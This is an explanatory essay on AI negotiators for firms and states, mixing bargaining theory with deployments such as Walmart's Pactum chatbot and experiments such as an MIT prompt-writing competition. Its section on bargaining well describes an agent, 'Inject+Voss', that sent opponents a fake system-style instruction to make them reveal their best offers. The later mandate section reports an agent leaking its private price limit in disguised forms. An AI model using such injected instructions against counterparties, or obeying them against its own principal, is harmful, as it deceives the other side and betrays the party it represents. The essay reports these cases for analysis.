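# Can AI Systems Negotiate Stable Agreements for States and Firms?

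## What it means for an AI system to negotiate for someone

In a negotiation, parties whose interests partly conflict look for terms that each prefers to no deal. Much of this work is done by representatives, such as a purchasing manager who bargains for a company or a diplomat who bargains for a government. Companies have begun to give some of it to software, including large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can read an offer in ordinary prose and write a counteroffer. An agent's principal is the person, firm or state the agent negotiates for. An AI negotiator is an AI agent that makes, accepts or rejects offers for a principal.

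Whether AI negotiators can reach lasting agreements that serve their respective principals depends on how well they bargain and on what happens after they agree. At that later stage, the quality of the AI may matter less than the circumstances. A poor contract can last for years because a court would enforce it, and even a clever one can collapse within a week if either side profits from abandoning it. Firms can usually turn to courts but states mostly cannot, so results from commerce may not carry over to diplomacy.

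### Adviser, delegate and go-between

An AI system can occupy quite different positions in a negotiation, and evidence about one position does not settle much about the others.

An AI adviser helps a human who still does the talking and the deciding. *Chatbot Negotiations*, an article from the Program on Negotiation, a research consortium based at Harvard Law School, describes how the business-school lecturer Holly Schroth asked ChatGPT hundreds of questions about salary talks. ChatGPT produced usable scripts when she asked narrow follow-up questions, but the pay ranges it gave for particular jobs were too wide to be much help. Bad advice of this kind does limited damage because a person can ignore it.

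An AI delegate can make a deal for its principal under a mandate that sets its goals, limits and authority, so a mistake within that authority binds the principal. People are wary of delegating this much, perhaps more than their own interests warrant. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips, which each player privately valued differently. Every group played three games with help from the same AI, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one game it recommended moves as an adviser, in another it criticised moves the player had drafted as a coach, and in another the player could let it trade on its own as a delegate. Some 44% of players liked the adviser best and 19% the delegate, yet only access to the delegate raised the groups' total gains by a statistically significant amount. The AI's proposals created more joint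 value than the humans' own in all three games, but players who received only suggestions edited, overrode or ignored them. The game left little room for conversation, and each trade cleared as soon as the players accepted it, so they had no opportunity to break an agreement.

A neutral go-between works for both sides and makes no offers on behalf of either. It can step in during a dispute or after the parties have reached a deal. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), an LLM watched a live dispute and could intervene, under instructions to stay neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. In Yang and Nyarko's *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), two people first struck a deal on their own. An LLM then interviewed each of them in confidence and drafted a replacement, which took effect only if both accepted it. This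 type of go-between needs both parties to be willing to tell it things they would not tell each other, but it does not need to be good at haggling.

### A sale with 40 to divide

Suppose a seller can supply a good at a cost of 60 and the good is worth 100 to a buyer. If neither has a better offer elsewhere, the seller will accept nothing below 60 and the buyer will pay nothing above 100. These figures are their reservation values, the worst terms each would accept rather than have no deal. The range between them is the bargaining zone. Outside offers can change this range. For example, if another customer would pay the seller 70, the seller's reservation value rises to 70 and the zone shrinks to between 70 and 100.

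The surplus is the total gain that a deal creates over no deal. At a price of 80, the seller and the buyer each gain 20. At 95, the seller gains 35 and the buyer gains 5. The sum is 40 at every price in the zone, so haggling over price alone divides the surplus but cannot enlarge it.

Terms other than price can increase the total gain. Suppose delivery a week early is worth an extra 8 to the buyer and costs the seller an extra 3. If the parties switch from standard delivery at a price of 80 to early delivery at 85, the seller's gain rises from 20 to 22 and the buyer's from 20 to 23. Economists call this a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off.

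The parties can't do this simple arithmetic because neither can see both sides' numbers. *Game Over* (Eidenmüller, 2024), an essay by a professor of commercial law at Oxford, gives the standard reasons why negotiators struggle to see which deals are possible. Each side knows its own alternatives but seldom the other's, the two may lack the imagination to combine their preferences well, and both have something to gain from lying. Suppose the seller falsely claims a cost of 85 and the buyer falsely claims a limit of 75. Such statements are cheap talk, meaning that they are free to make and bind no one, but if both sides stick to them, the parties lose a sale worth 40.

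Eidenmüller argues that large companies will probably have better data and better tools than the people they deal with, and will offer them only slightly more than their next-best alternative. In the example, a big retailer's software would offer the seller 61, leaving the retailer with 39 of the 40 in gains. Eidenmüller also considers the possibility that AI tools will show both parties the range of prices they would both accept, leading them to split the difference at 80, but thinks this is less likely. The forecast rests more on contract theory than on measurements, but it shows that a deal can be efficient and still leave one side with almost none of the gains.

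### Bargaining well enough

A workable standard for a principal to apply to an AI negotiator has four parts. It doesn't require perfection, since human negotiators aren't perfect either.

The negotiator should reach a deal when one is possible. Researchers track this with the deal rate, the share of negotiations that end in agreement, but the rate is meaningful only when a bargaining zone exists. If the good were worth only 50 to the buyer, the right outcome would be no sale, because any deal would leave at least one side worse off.

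The agent should also waste little of the surplus. It can lose value by overlooking early delivery or by taking too long to agree. If each extra round of offers reduces the remaining surplus by a tenth, a deal in the third round leaves about 32 of the original 40.

Negotiating for someone also means staying within the limits they set. If a seller's reservation value is 60, an agent that agrees to 55 leaves the seller 5 worse off than with no deal. Limits can differ from reservation values, since the same seller may set a floor of 70 for its own reasons. They can also cover more than price, such as what the agent may promise or reveal.

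In practice, a system can meet one part of this standard and fail another. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract between LLM agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but in 19.2% of the negotiations between the weakest class of models, an agent accepted a contract that lost money for one of the parties. A deal rate counts these contracts as successes. The figure was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the safeguards that surround commercial systems, such as approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off, so their results describe the models alone. A firm that checks each draft against its own cost file would catch the sale at 55 before anyone signed.

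Finally, the outcome should not depend on a trick. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition of more than 180,000 negotiations in which one strong performer, an agent called "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a message styled as a system instruction. The message asked them to list three offers, from their opening to their best and final, and assured them that the sender would not see the reply. If the buyer's agent in the example falls for this, it reveals the figure of 100 and ends up paying 99. The two sides have still reached a deal without wasting any surplus, and the buyer's agent has stayed within its limit, so the outcome meets the first three requirements and fails only the fourth. It is not always clear what counts as a trick, because ordinary bluffing also works by creating false beliefs. But an experienced buyer knows to discount a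 seller's talk of high costs, whereas the fake instruction exploits an agent's confusion about whose orders it is following.

None of this requires an even split. A seller who gets 95 through patience and a good outside offer has bargained well, and the buyer, who is 5 better off than with no deal, has no complaint under any of the four headings. Who gains more is a separate question, though many principals will care about it most.

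### What makes a deal stable

An agreement is stable if it meets two conditions. The first is that neither side gains by breaking it. Suppose the parties settle on 80 with delivery next month, and in the meantime another buyer offers the seller 95. The seller will be tempted to break the contract for the extra 15 unless doing so costs more than that. A court might award damages, or the original buyer might take years of future orders elsewhere. An agreement is self-enforcing if each party gains more by keeping it than by breaking it, even without an outside enforcer.

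The second condition is that neither side would reopen the deal on learning what the other knew. It covers only hidden knowledge that would have changed a side's decision to sign. Suppose a seller charges 80 for a good and knows of a defect that cuts its worth to the buyer to 70. The buyer is 10 worse off than with no deal, and has good reason to withhold payment or sue. Regret about the price doesn't count, because almost no bargain would meet the condition if it did. A seller who got 80 will want more on hearing that the buyer would have paid 100, but the buyer would refuse, and the seller still prefers 80 to no sale.

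In a less serious case, which may be common, both sides would gladly trade their contract for a better one if they knew each other's private information. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, 344 people negotiated over the sale of a web domain, and the pairs that got a replacement proposal from the go-between (OpenAI's GPT-4.1) adopted it 87% of the time. The proposals rarely changed the price but added other terms, which the parties' own agreements almost never contained. The scenario came from a teaching case and the participants knew they were not competing with each other for their bonuses, so the rate would probably be lower in real commerce. Reopening a deal by mutual consent harms neither side. It is a sign that the first deal missed possible gains, which is a much smaller worry than a concealed defect.

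### Where firms already use AI negotiators

Walmart, which has more than 100,000 suppliers, is the best-documented user of AI negotiation systems. About 20% of its suppliers were on standard terms, often without any negotiation, according to Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, which a Walmart vice president co-wrote. Hiring enough human buyers to bargain with these suppliers would have cost more than it brought in. So in 2021 Walmart tested a chatbot from Pactum on 89 Canadian suppliers of things its stores use, such as shopping carts. The chatbot sought better payment schedules and offered in return to soften Walmart's right to end a contract at will. It closed deals with 64% of the suppliers in an average of 11 days, according to the Program on Negotiation.

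There is some doubt about how much bargaining took place. Eidenmüller, who looks at the same project, compares the suppliers' experience to ticking boxes on a strictly limited menu. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, researchers who interviewed managers at Walmart and the Danish shipping company Maersk describe a similar process, in which the buyer's staff decide beforehand which trade-offs are acceptable, the software follows fixed rules that exclude surprise results, and a person represents the supplier. IEEE Spectrum's *Contract negotiation bots could soon be on both sides of the table* adds that the language models in Pactum's system gather information and identify vendors but do not write new clauses. By these accounts, the LLM at Walmart had much less freedom than the agents in Liang and Xu's own experiment, although they refer to Walmart's "LLM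 agents".

Walmart has widened the range of contracts its AI negotiates. In April 2023 it used the chatbot only for smaller equipment contracts, never for goods it sells, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot*. Two years later, *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) described Walmart's AI as settling replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval, which makes it a full delegate.

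Maersk is more cautious. Emerj's *Navigating Global Procurement Challenges in Shipping* reports that it has used automated negotiation since 2021 in smaller operations, particularly one-off trucking jobs. A human expert approves the final agreement, according to Revilla and Saenz. The supplier website of Vodafone, the telecoms group, lists contract negotiation among the functions of its "Autonomous Procurement Platform". Revilla and Saenz class Vodafone's system as semi-autonomous, with the software working within set limits on maintenance and operations contracts and people making the critical decisions.

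Firms leave big contracts to human negotiators. Strategic suppliers and major contracts still call for human judgment, according to a promotional interview for Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026), and a vendor has little motive to concede this if it isn't true. This may be partly because such deals depend on relationships. Tim Baarslag, who studies automated negotiation at the Dutch research institute CWI, says in the institute's *Negotiating with a robot* that AI still has trouble working out what a company's relationship with a supplier is worth. Thunderbird's *Pactum's AI Contract Negotiations*, a business-school case study, found that maintaining supplier relationships was also a difficulty in the Walmart and Maersk pilots.

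These systems sign binding contracts, as PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) points out, while corporate rules on how much authority to give them lag behind. But they are weak evidence about AI agents that bargain freely with each other, because most documented cases have a person on the supplier's side. Agents have negotiated with each other mainly in experiments and trials, such as Project Deal, in which AI agents traded the belongings of employees at the AI company Anthropic. The deployments are also a weak test of stability. A small supplier that signs with Walmart's chatbot is bound by contract law and could lose a very large customer by breaking the deal, just as it would if a human buyer had made the same offer.

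## What bargaining theory says two parties can reach

To judge an AI negotiator, researchers need to know what perfectly rational bargainers would have achieved in its place. Economists have studied this question since 1950, and their answers depend mainly on what the parties know about each other. If a buyer and seller each know how much the deal is worth to the other, they should agree on a predictable price immediately. If they don't, even perfectly rational bargainers will sometimes miss a sale that would have benefited both.

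### Nash's solution

The oldest of these benchmarks comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Nash idealised both bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. He ignored the haggling and listed four conditions that a sensible agreement should meet. No other available deal should be better for both parties. Parties in identical positions should gain equally. Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen should not change the agreement, and neither should changing the units used to measure either party's satisfaction. Nash proved that the only agreement meeting all four conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over no deal.

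In the earlier example, the seller has a cost of 60 and the buyer values the good at 100. At a price of 75, their gains are 15 and 25, and the product is 375. At 80, the midpoint, each gains 20 and the product reaches its maximum of 400. Nash's solution gives both sides the same profit whenever money is a fair measure of satisfaction for both. Tests of LLM agents often use this midpoint as a benchmark, as *Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) does.

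Now suppose another customer would pay the seller 70. The seller's gain is then the price minus 70, and the product of the two gains is highest at a price of 85, where each side gains 15. The seller's alternative has improved by 10, which raises the price by 5.

Whether the price moves to 85 depends on how the talks might end. If they could collapse by accident, leaving the seller with the rival bid of 70, it makes sense to treat 70 as the no-deal outcome. But if talks end only when someone chooses to leave, a seller who expects 80 won't leave for 70, so the buyer can ignore the rival bid and the price stays at 80. The buyer would have to match a rival bid of 90. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, found that this account predicted people's bargains well compared with the usual method of putting the outside offer straight into Nash's formula. A buyer's agent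 that raises its offer from 80 to 85 on hearing of a rival bid of 70 may therefore be conceding unnecessarily.

### Alternating offers and the value of patience

Nash's solution gives a price but doesn't describe how the parties reach it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein modeled the haggling in 1982. In his model, one party proposes a split. The other either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes a counteroffer in the next round, with no limit on the number of rounds. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes this procedure as familiar from street markets and bazaars.

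Each party values a gain less the later it arrives. Its discount factor, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures its patience. A party with a δ of 0.9 values a gain of 10 in the next round the same as a gain of 9 now. Both sides know all the numbers, including each other's discount factors.

Rubinstein proved that if no one believes threats that the other side would not want to carry out, this game has only one outcome. The parties agree in the first round, and the first proposer gets a share of the surplus equal to

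(1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2),

where δ1 is the proposer's patience and δ2 is the responder's. Suppose the buyer goes first with a δ of 0.9 and the seller's δ is 0.8. The buyer's share is 0.2/0.28, or about 71%. That is 28.6 of the 40, so the price is about 71.4.

It is easiest to see why patience helps in a game with a fixed number of rounds. If the buyer makes a single offer and the game ends, the seller will take anything above 60, so the buyer gets nearly all of the 40. If there is a second round in which the seller makes the last offer, the seller could wait and get 40, which is worth 32 to it today. The buyer therefore has to offer 32 immediately and keeps 8. With three rounds, the buyer makes the last offer again. It would get 40 in round three, which is worth 36 to it in round two, so the seller could keep only 4 in that round. To the seller, 4 in round two is worth 3.2 in round one, so the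 buyer offers 3.2 and keeps 36.8. As the number of rounds grows, making the last offer matters less, and the buyer's gain approaches 28.6.

At every step, the proposer offers exactly what waiting would be worth to the other side. Waiting is worth less to an impatient party, so that party accepts less. It gets less even if the two sides agree in the first round, because both can foresee what would happen if they waited.

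Going first helps a little. If the seller opened instead, the price would be about 74.3. Ray (2006) shows in the lecture notes *Binding Agreements I* that when both sides in Rubinstein's model have the same δ, the proposer gets a share of 1/(1 + δ). That share is 52.6% when δ is 0.9 and 50.3% when δ is 0.99, so the split is close to Nash's when the parties are very patient. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, established this link to Nash's solution more generally, for parties who dislike delay and for parties who fear that talks will break down.

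Fast rounds remove the advantage of going first but not the advantage of patience. If the buyer and the seller in the example could exchange offers almost instantly but were each as impatient as before, the buyer would still get about 68%.

LLM agents exchange offers within seconds, which makes it less clear what their patience means. Liang and Xu, who compared their supply-chain negotiators with a model related to Rubinstein's, distinguish the principal's real cost of delay from the patience the principal writes into the agent's instructions, since the two need not match.

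The exact split also depends heavily on the formula's assumptions. Suppose delay costs each side a fixed sum per round instead of a percentage. If a round costs the buyer 1 and the seller 2, a buyer who goes first gets the entire surplus and pays 60. If the costs are reversed, the same buyer gains only 1 and pays 99. Binmore and colleagues also point out in their survey that if two people can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and both have discount factors above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium. They thought this would seldom matter, because bargainers usually judge money more finely than the cost of delay. That may not be true of software that makes an offer every few seconds in round numbers.

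### When each side's limit is private

Nash and Rubinstein both assume that the buyer knows the seller's cost and the seller knows what the good is worth to the buyer. In most real negotiations, neither side knows this about the other. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that some loss of the gains from trade is then unavoidable.

Their theorem concerns one seller with one item and one buyer. Each knows its own valuation and regards the other's as a random draw from a range. The draws are independent, every value within each range is possible, and the ranges overlap, so neither side can be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. Both parties are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average gain. Either can refuse to take part, and no outsider puts in money. Under these conditions, no bargaining rules can lead rational, self-interested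 parties to trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

Myerson and Satterthwaite used the revelation principle to cover every possible set of rules in one proof. Any procedure can be replaced by a referee who asks each side for its limit in confidence and then plays that side's best strategy on its behalf. Neither side has a reason to lie, since a lie would only make the referee play a worse strategy for it. The proof therefore only has to consider referees to whom both sides tell the truth.

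The difficulty is that each side needs an incentive to be honest. A buyer who values the good at 100 can always behave like one who values it at 80, and will do so unless the truth brings at least as much. One way to guarantee honesty is to charge the buyer the seller's cost and pay the seller the buyer's value, so that neither can improve its own price by lying. But if the seller's cost is 60, the buyer pays 60 and the seller receives 100, and a third party has to supply the other 40. When costs and values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that full efficiency needs an average subsidy of at least 1/6, which is as much as the trade itself can create on average.

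Without a subsidy, the parties can miss trades that would benefit them both. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, studied a procedure in which each side submits a sealed price, and the two sides trade at the midpoint only if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask. When costs and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing) in which a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12. In this equilibrium, they trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4.

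On a scale of 0 to 100, a seller with a cost of 60 asks for 65. A buyer with a value of 100 bids 75, and they trade at 70. But a buyer with a value of 80 bids about 61.7, so they miss a sale that would have created a gain of 20. The seller asks for more than its cost and the buyer bids less than its value because a slightly greedier offer improves the price in every sale that still happens and loses only sales that were barely worth making.

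If every worthwhile sale went through, the average gain would be 1/6, or about 0.167. The equilibrium yields 9/64, or about 0.141, which is 84% of that. The parties miss 44% of the worthwhile sales, but these are the ones with the least to gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no other bargaining rules do better in this case, so rational parties would get at most 84% even without sealed offers.

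People seem to behave much as Chatterjee and Samuelson calculated. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two experiments in which participants bargained for 50 rounds under these rules. Their bids and asks agreed well with the equilibrium.

Talking for longer doesn't solve the problem. In the model in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, the parties reveal their limits gradually, at a rate that depends on how much they lose from delay. A seller with a low cost loses more by waiting, so holding out is believable evidence of a high cost. But the delay that makes this evidence believable also reduces the surplus.

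### Why cleverer agents don't escape the loss

The parties in Myerson and Satterthwaite's model already bargain optimally. They still miss some deals that would benefit both of them, because each has an incentive to conceal how much it values the deal. Greater intelligence would only help an agent work out how far to shade its offer.

Honest agents could do better, because every worthwhile sale would go through if both sides always submitted their true limits as sealed offers. But a seller with a cost of 60 that knew the buyer was honest could raise its average gain from 4 to about 5.3 by asking for 73 instead of 60. The buyer has the same incentive to misstate its limit, so each principal would want to replace its honest agent with a shrewder one.

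This may explain an odd result from an early test. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024), two copies of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra haggled without knowing each other's limits. They traded about 92% of the time, compared with upper bounds of around 74% in related theoretical models. The comparison is loose because none of those models matched the experiment exactly. Still, agents that don't exploit every advantage can close more deals than perfectly rational ones, and their high deal rate might not last once their principals start training them to win.

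High deal rates can also come from an easy test. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiments, the seller's limit for a kilogram of rice always lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so both could always have accepted $2.10. The theorem applies only when the ranges overlap, so deal rates in this design can't show whether LLM agents avoid the loss.

The loss can shrink or disappear when other conditions of the theorem fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2, which either side may refuse, produces every worthwhile sale. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that an extra unit of money is worth the same to a party however much it has. They find that efficient trade is then possible if private information doesn't affect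 the parties' preferences too strongly. Competition also reduces the loss, and a later version of the paper cites several proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow.

An AI system might reduce the loss by changing what the parties know. A buyer's agent that could estimate the seller's cost accurately from public data would face less uncertainty, and a neutral intermediary might learn things that neither side would tell the other. The theorem leaves room for improvement through such changes to the information or the rules.

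### Trading one issue for another

When a deal covers more than price, each party can give way on what matters less to it. Suppose the price stays at 80 while the parties discuss delivery and payment. As before, early delivery is worth 8 to the buyer and costs the seller 3. Payment on delivery, instead of 60 days later, is worth 6 to the seller and costs the buyer 2.

| Terms at a price of 80 | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Total |
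|---|---|---|---|
| Standard delivery, payment after 60 days | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Early delivery, payment after 60 days | 28 | 17 | 45 |
| Standard delivery, payment on delivery | 18 | 26 | 44 |
| Early delivery, payment on delivery | 26 | 23 | 49 |

Starting from the standard terms, either change alone leaves one side worse off, so agents that settle issues one at a time might reject both, even though the two changes together benefit both sides. If the parties instead met halfway on each issue, and half a concession had half the effect, the total would be only 44.5. Once the parties have found the best terms, they can still argue about price. Nash's solution would move it to 81.5, so that each gains 24.5.

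In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have no money, but they own nine small items between them and value them differently. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, because he can compensate Jack only with goods. Parties that cannot easily pay each other may have to accept some waste of this kind.

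To find these trades, the parties need to know each other's priorities, but revealing them is risky. If a buyer admits that early delivery is worth 8, the seller can charge 7 for it. The parties also have more to hide when they negotiate over more issues. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) analyses a two-asset negotiation in which each party's private information consists of three numbers, compared with one in the classic problem.

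### What the theory leaves out

These models describe parties who bargain for themselves and know what they want. An AI negotiator instead works from instructions that may misstate its principal's limits or omit an issue. Binmore and colleagues also set aside what a just agreement would be and how bargainers discover which deals are feasible. Finding feasible deals may be most of an agent's task when it negotiates a long contract.

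Binding threats would also change the predictions. If a buyer could commit to paying no more than 61, the seller could do no better than to accept that price. Rubinstein's model excludes such commitments, on the view that people can rarely make them and that a "final offer" is usually a bluff.

The largest omission in the bargaining models is what happens after the parties agree. Accepting an offer ends Rubinstein's game, and the deal takes effect. Nash's 1953 follow-up paper, *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, describes the parties' joint plan as one "that should be assumed to be enforceable". That assumption is safer for firms than for governments. The models give a seller who has agreed to 71.4 no reason to refuse a later offer of 75. Where neither a court nor the hope of future business gives the parties a reason to keep their agreement, they may do better with a smaller deal that both will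 keep than with the one that would create the most value if both kept it.

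## Giving an AI negotiator its instructions and its authority

A principal that uses an AI negotiator has to put what it wants into a mandate, and the agent has to guess whatever the mandate omits.

### Stating preferences and limits

Suppose the seller in the earlier example, whose cost is 60, tells her agent to get the highest price it can and to accept nothing below 70. One buyer offers 85 for early delivery and another offers 84 for standard delivery. The agent takes the 85. Early delivery costs the seller an extra 3, so she ends up 2 worse off than if the agent had taken the 84. Her floor of 70 doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out low prices and doesn't rank the acceptable offers.

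People leave out such priorities partly because they notice them only when something goes wrong. For *Designing for Human-Agent Alignment* (2024), researchers asked ten people to imagine that an agent was selling a used camera for them, then showed them transcripts in which it had bargained badly. The researchers wanted to learn how people expected the agent to behave, handle exceptional cases and communicate with its owner, none of which an instruction to sell the camera for at least $200 covers.

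An interview can bring out some priorities that a principal would forget to write down. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about their belongings, and each person's answers became the instructions for their agent. But an interviewer can also miss these priorities if it doesn't know to ask about them.

When its instructions don't cover a situation, the agent relies on habits from its training and design, which the principal did not choose. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may also reflect the interests of its developer, a platform or an advertiser. They call these parties "shadow principals".

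Price limits are easier to state than preferences, but the agent also has to keep them secret. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026) describes a prototype from an association of business-software companies, in which a retailer's agent needed 100 tents and could pay up to $94 each. The agent explained its offers in ordinary prose and revealed a private figure, once as "9.168k" and once in an unusual character set. The developers now run a test that compares numerical values instead of text and rejects any version of the software that leaks a private figure.

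An agent can also respect its limit and still bargain poorly. In an early set of 20 runs, when the buyer's agent had no strong rival offer to point to, it paid $91.88 on average and its full $94 limit three times. Every deal was within the mandate, so an audit would have found nothing wrong. Liang and Xu note that automation can spread a systematic error across many transactions, so such mistakes can add up.

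### The person behind the prompt

Principals who want the same thing can still get very different results. In a 2025 experiment, *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra had people write a "strategic playbook" for an AI agent that would buy a used Toyota Camry and another for an agent that would sell it. The buyer could get the car from a dealer for $22,000 and the seller could trade it in for $18,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Participants earned a bonus based on how much of this their agents won, and they could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. Because everyone had the same goal, differences in taste should not have affected the outcomes.

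The deals varied at least as much as those in a matching experiment in which people negotiated for themselves. If the model alone determined the result, they should have differed only through the randomness in its output. The participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about them. Embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, explained 63%, which suggests that the wording of the playbooks accounted for much of the variation. Better models didn't change the results much.

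Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an AI agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. They use "specification hazard" for the related danger that incomplete instructions will leave an agent pursuing something other than what its principal wanted. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem concerns a different uncertainty, in which each side knows its own interests and hides them from the other. With specification hazard, a principal may not know what its own agent is trying to achieve.

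Delegation may also weaken norms of fairness. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, a summary of what appears to be the same experiment, reports that about 35% of deals between people divided the gains equally, compared with roughly 14% between agents. It also reports that women did worse than men when they sold the car themselves but better when agents sold it for them. eLLMo sells AI-simulated customers, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that prompts convey differences between people. Its summary goes too far when it attributes to machine fluency all the variation that personal traits did not explain, since some of it could reflect effort or luck.

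### Warm agents and ruthless ones

The MIT competition of more than 180,000 negotiations tested which kinds of instructions work well. According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues ran it in February 2025 and published the results in PNAS in 2026. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents that all used the same small OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. In the final, 197 agents each faced every other agent in both roles, negotiating over a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract.

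The researchers measured how much value each agent won for itself, how much the two agents created together, how many messages they needed and what impression each left on the other. They then had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, score every prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning the forceful pursuit of one's own interests. A prompt could score highly on both. One researcher also scored a fifth of the prompts, and those scores agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

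Agents with warmer prompts did better overall because they reached more deals, even though they usually earned slightly less from each one. In the rental negotiation, 37% of talks failed. An agent received 500 points when talks failed and roughly 2,700 when they succeeded. Agents whose prompts scored 50 points higher on warmth earned about 90 fewer points per deal, but about 226 more per negotiation when failed talks were included.

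The table and employment negotiations followed the same pattern. In the chair negotiation, warmth was also associated with higher overall earnings, but the loss per deal was too small to distinguish from chance. Negotiators with more dominant prompts won more in the chair negotiation and more per completed deal in the employment negotiation, but had no clear advantage elsewhere.

MIT Sloan describes three AI negotiators with different instructions. The creator of "The Art of the Deal" told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned to get as much value as it could from the deal, and it did well at both. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out its goals, the importance of each issue and when to walk away before each negotiation.

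These findings are correlations across prompts. People chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have given better advice in other ways, so adding "be friendly" to a ruthless prompt might not help. Warmth and dominance together explained only about 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned from individual negotiations. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Curhan expects warmth to matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it will keep negotiating anyway. The competition also used one small model from 2024 and never had the same agents meet again with a memory of their last deal.

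Still, participants who entered both rounds seem to have learned the wrong lesson from their first results. On average, they made their prompts more dominant and less warm for the final.

### How much to delegate

A principal also has to decide which actions the agent can take without asking. The rules of Zhu and colleagues' chip-trading experiment may help explain why players preferred an adviser to a delegate. Players could not veto or change what the delegate did, and the researchers deliberately did not tell them that the AI was better than people at the game. Many of those who preferred the adviser said they wanted to stay in control.

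The drawback of this control was that players diluted the AI's advice. About 71% of people who asked the adviser for an offer submitted it unchanged. Those who edited it reduced the size of the trade more often than they increased it. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of players changed an offer after its feedback, and players kept to their first choice 96% of the time when deciding whether to accept someone else's offer.

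The evidence that the delegate served people better is weaker than the main result suggests. Groups with access to it captured about 8 percentage points more of the possible gains than unaided groups, which captured 54%. But the unaided groups came from an earlier study, and the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for testing three kinds of assistance. The AI also took more than 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left people using the adviser or coach less time to think.

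The individual benefit of delegating is less certain still. In games with the delegate, players who never used it to make an offer gained slightly more on average than those who did. They may have been better bargainers, or benefited from the good offers that other players' delegates made. If the offers explain the difference, each player has an incentive to leave the delegating to others.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a "veto window", in which the agent's decision takes effect unless the principal cancels it within a set time. A spending threshold is simpler. In MACH Alliance's prototype, the agent could accept any offer within its mandate, but a person had to approve payments above $9,100. The developers deliberately set this figure close to the usual total, and 53% to 64% of the runs with AI-driven negotiation stopped for approval. A threshold this low keeps a person in charge but loses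 much of the speed automation was meant to provide.

### When a strict mandate wins better terms

Restrictions on an agent protect against mistakes, and they can also be a bargaining tactic. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, for example by sending an agent whose instructions are hard to change.

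Suppose the buyer sends an agent that cannot pay more than 65. If the seller believes this, she should accept 65, which leaves the buyer with 35 of the 40 in gains. But the seller can use the same tactic and send an agent that cannot accept less than 95.

| Gains to buyer and seller | Seller's agent is flexible | Seller's agent cannot go below 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's agent is flexible | 20 and 20 | 5 and 35 |
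| Buyer's agent cannot go above 65 | 35 and 5 | 0 and 0 |

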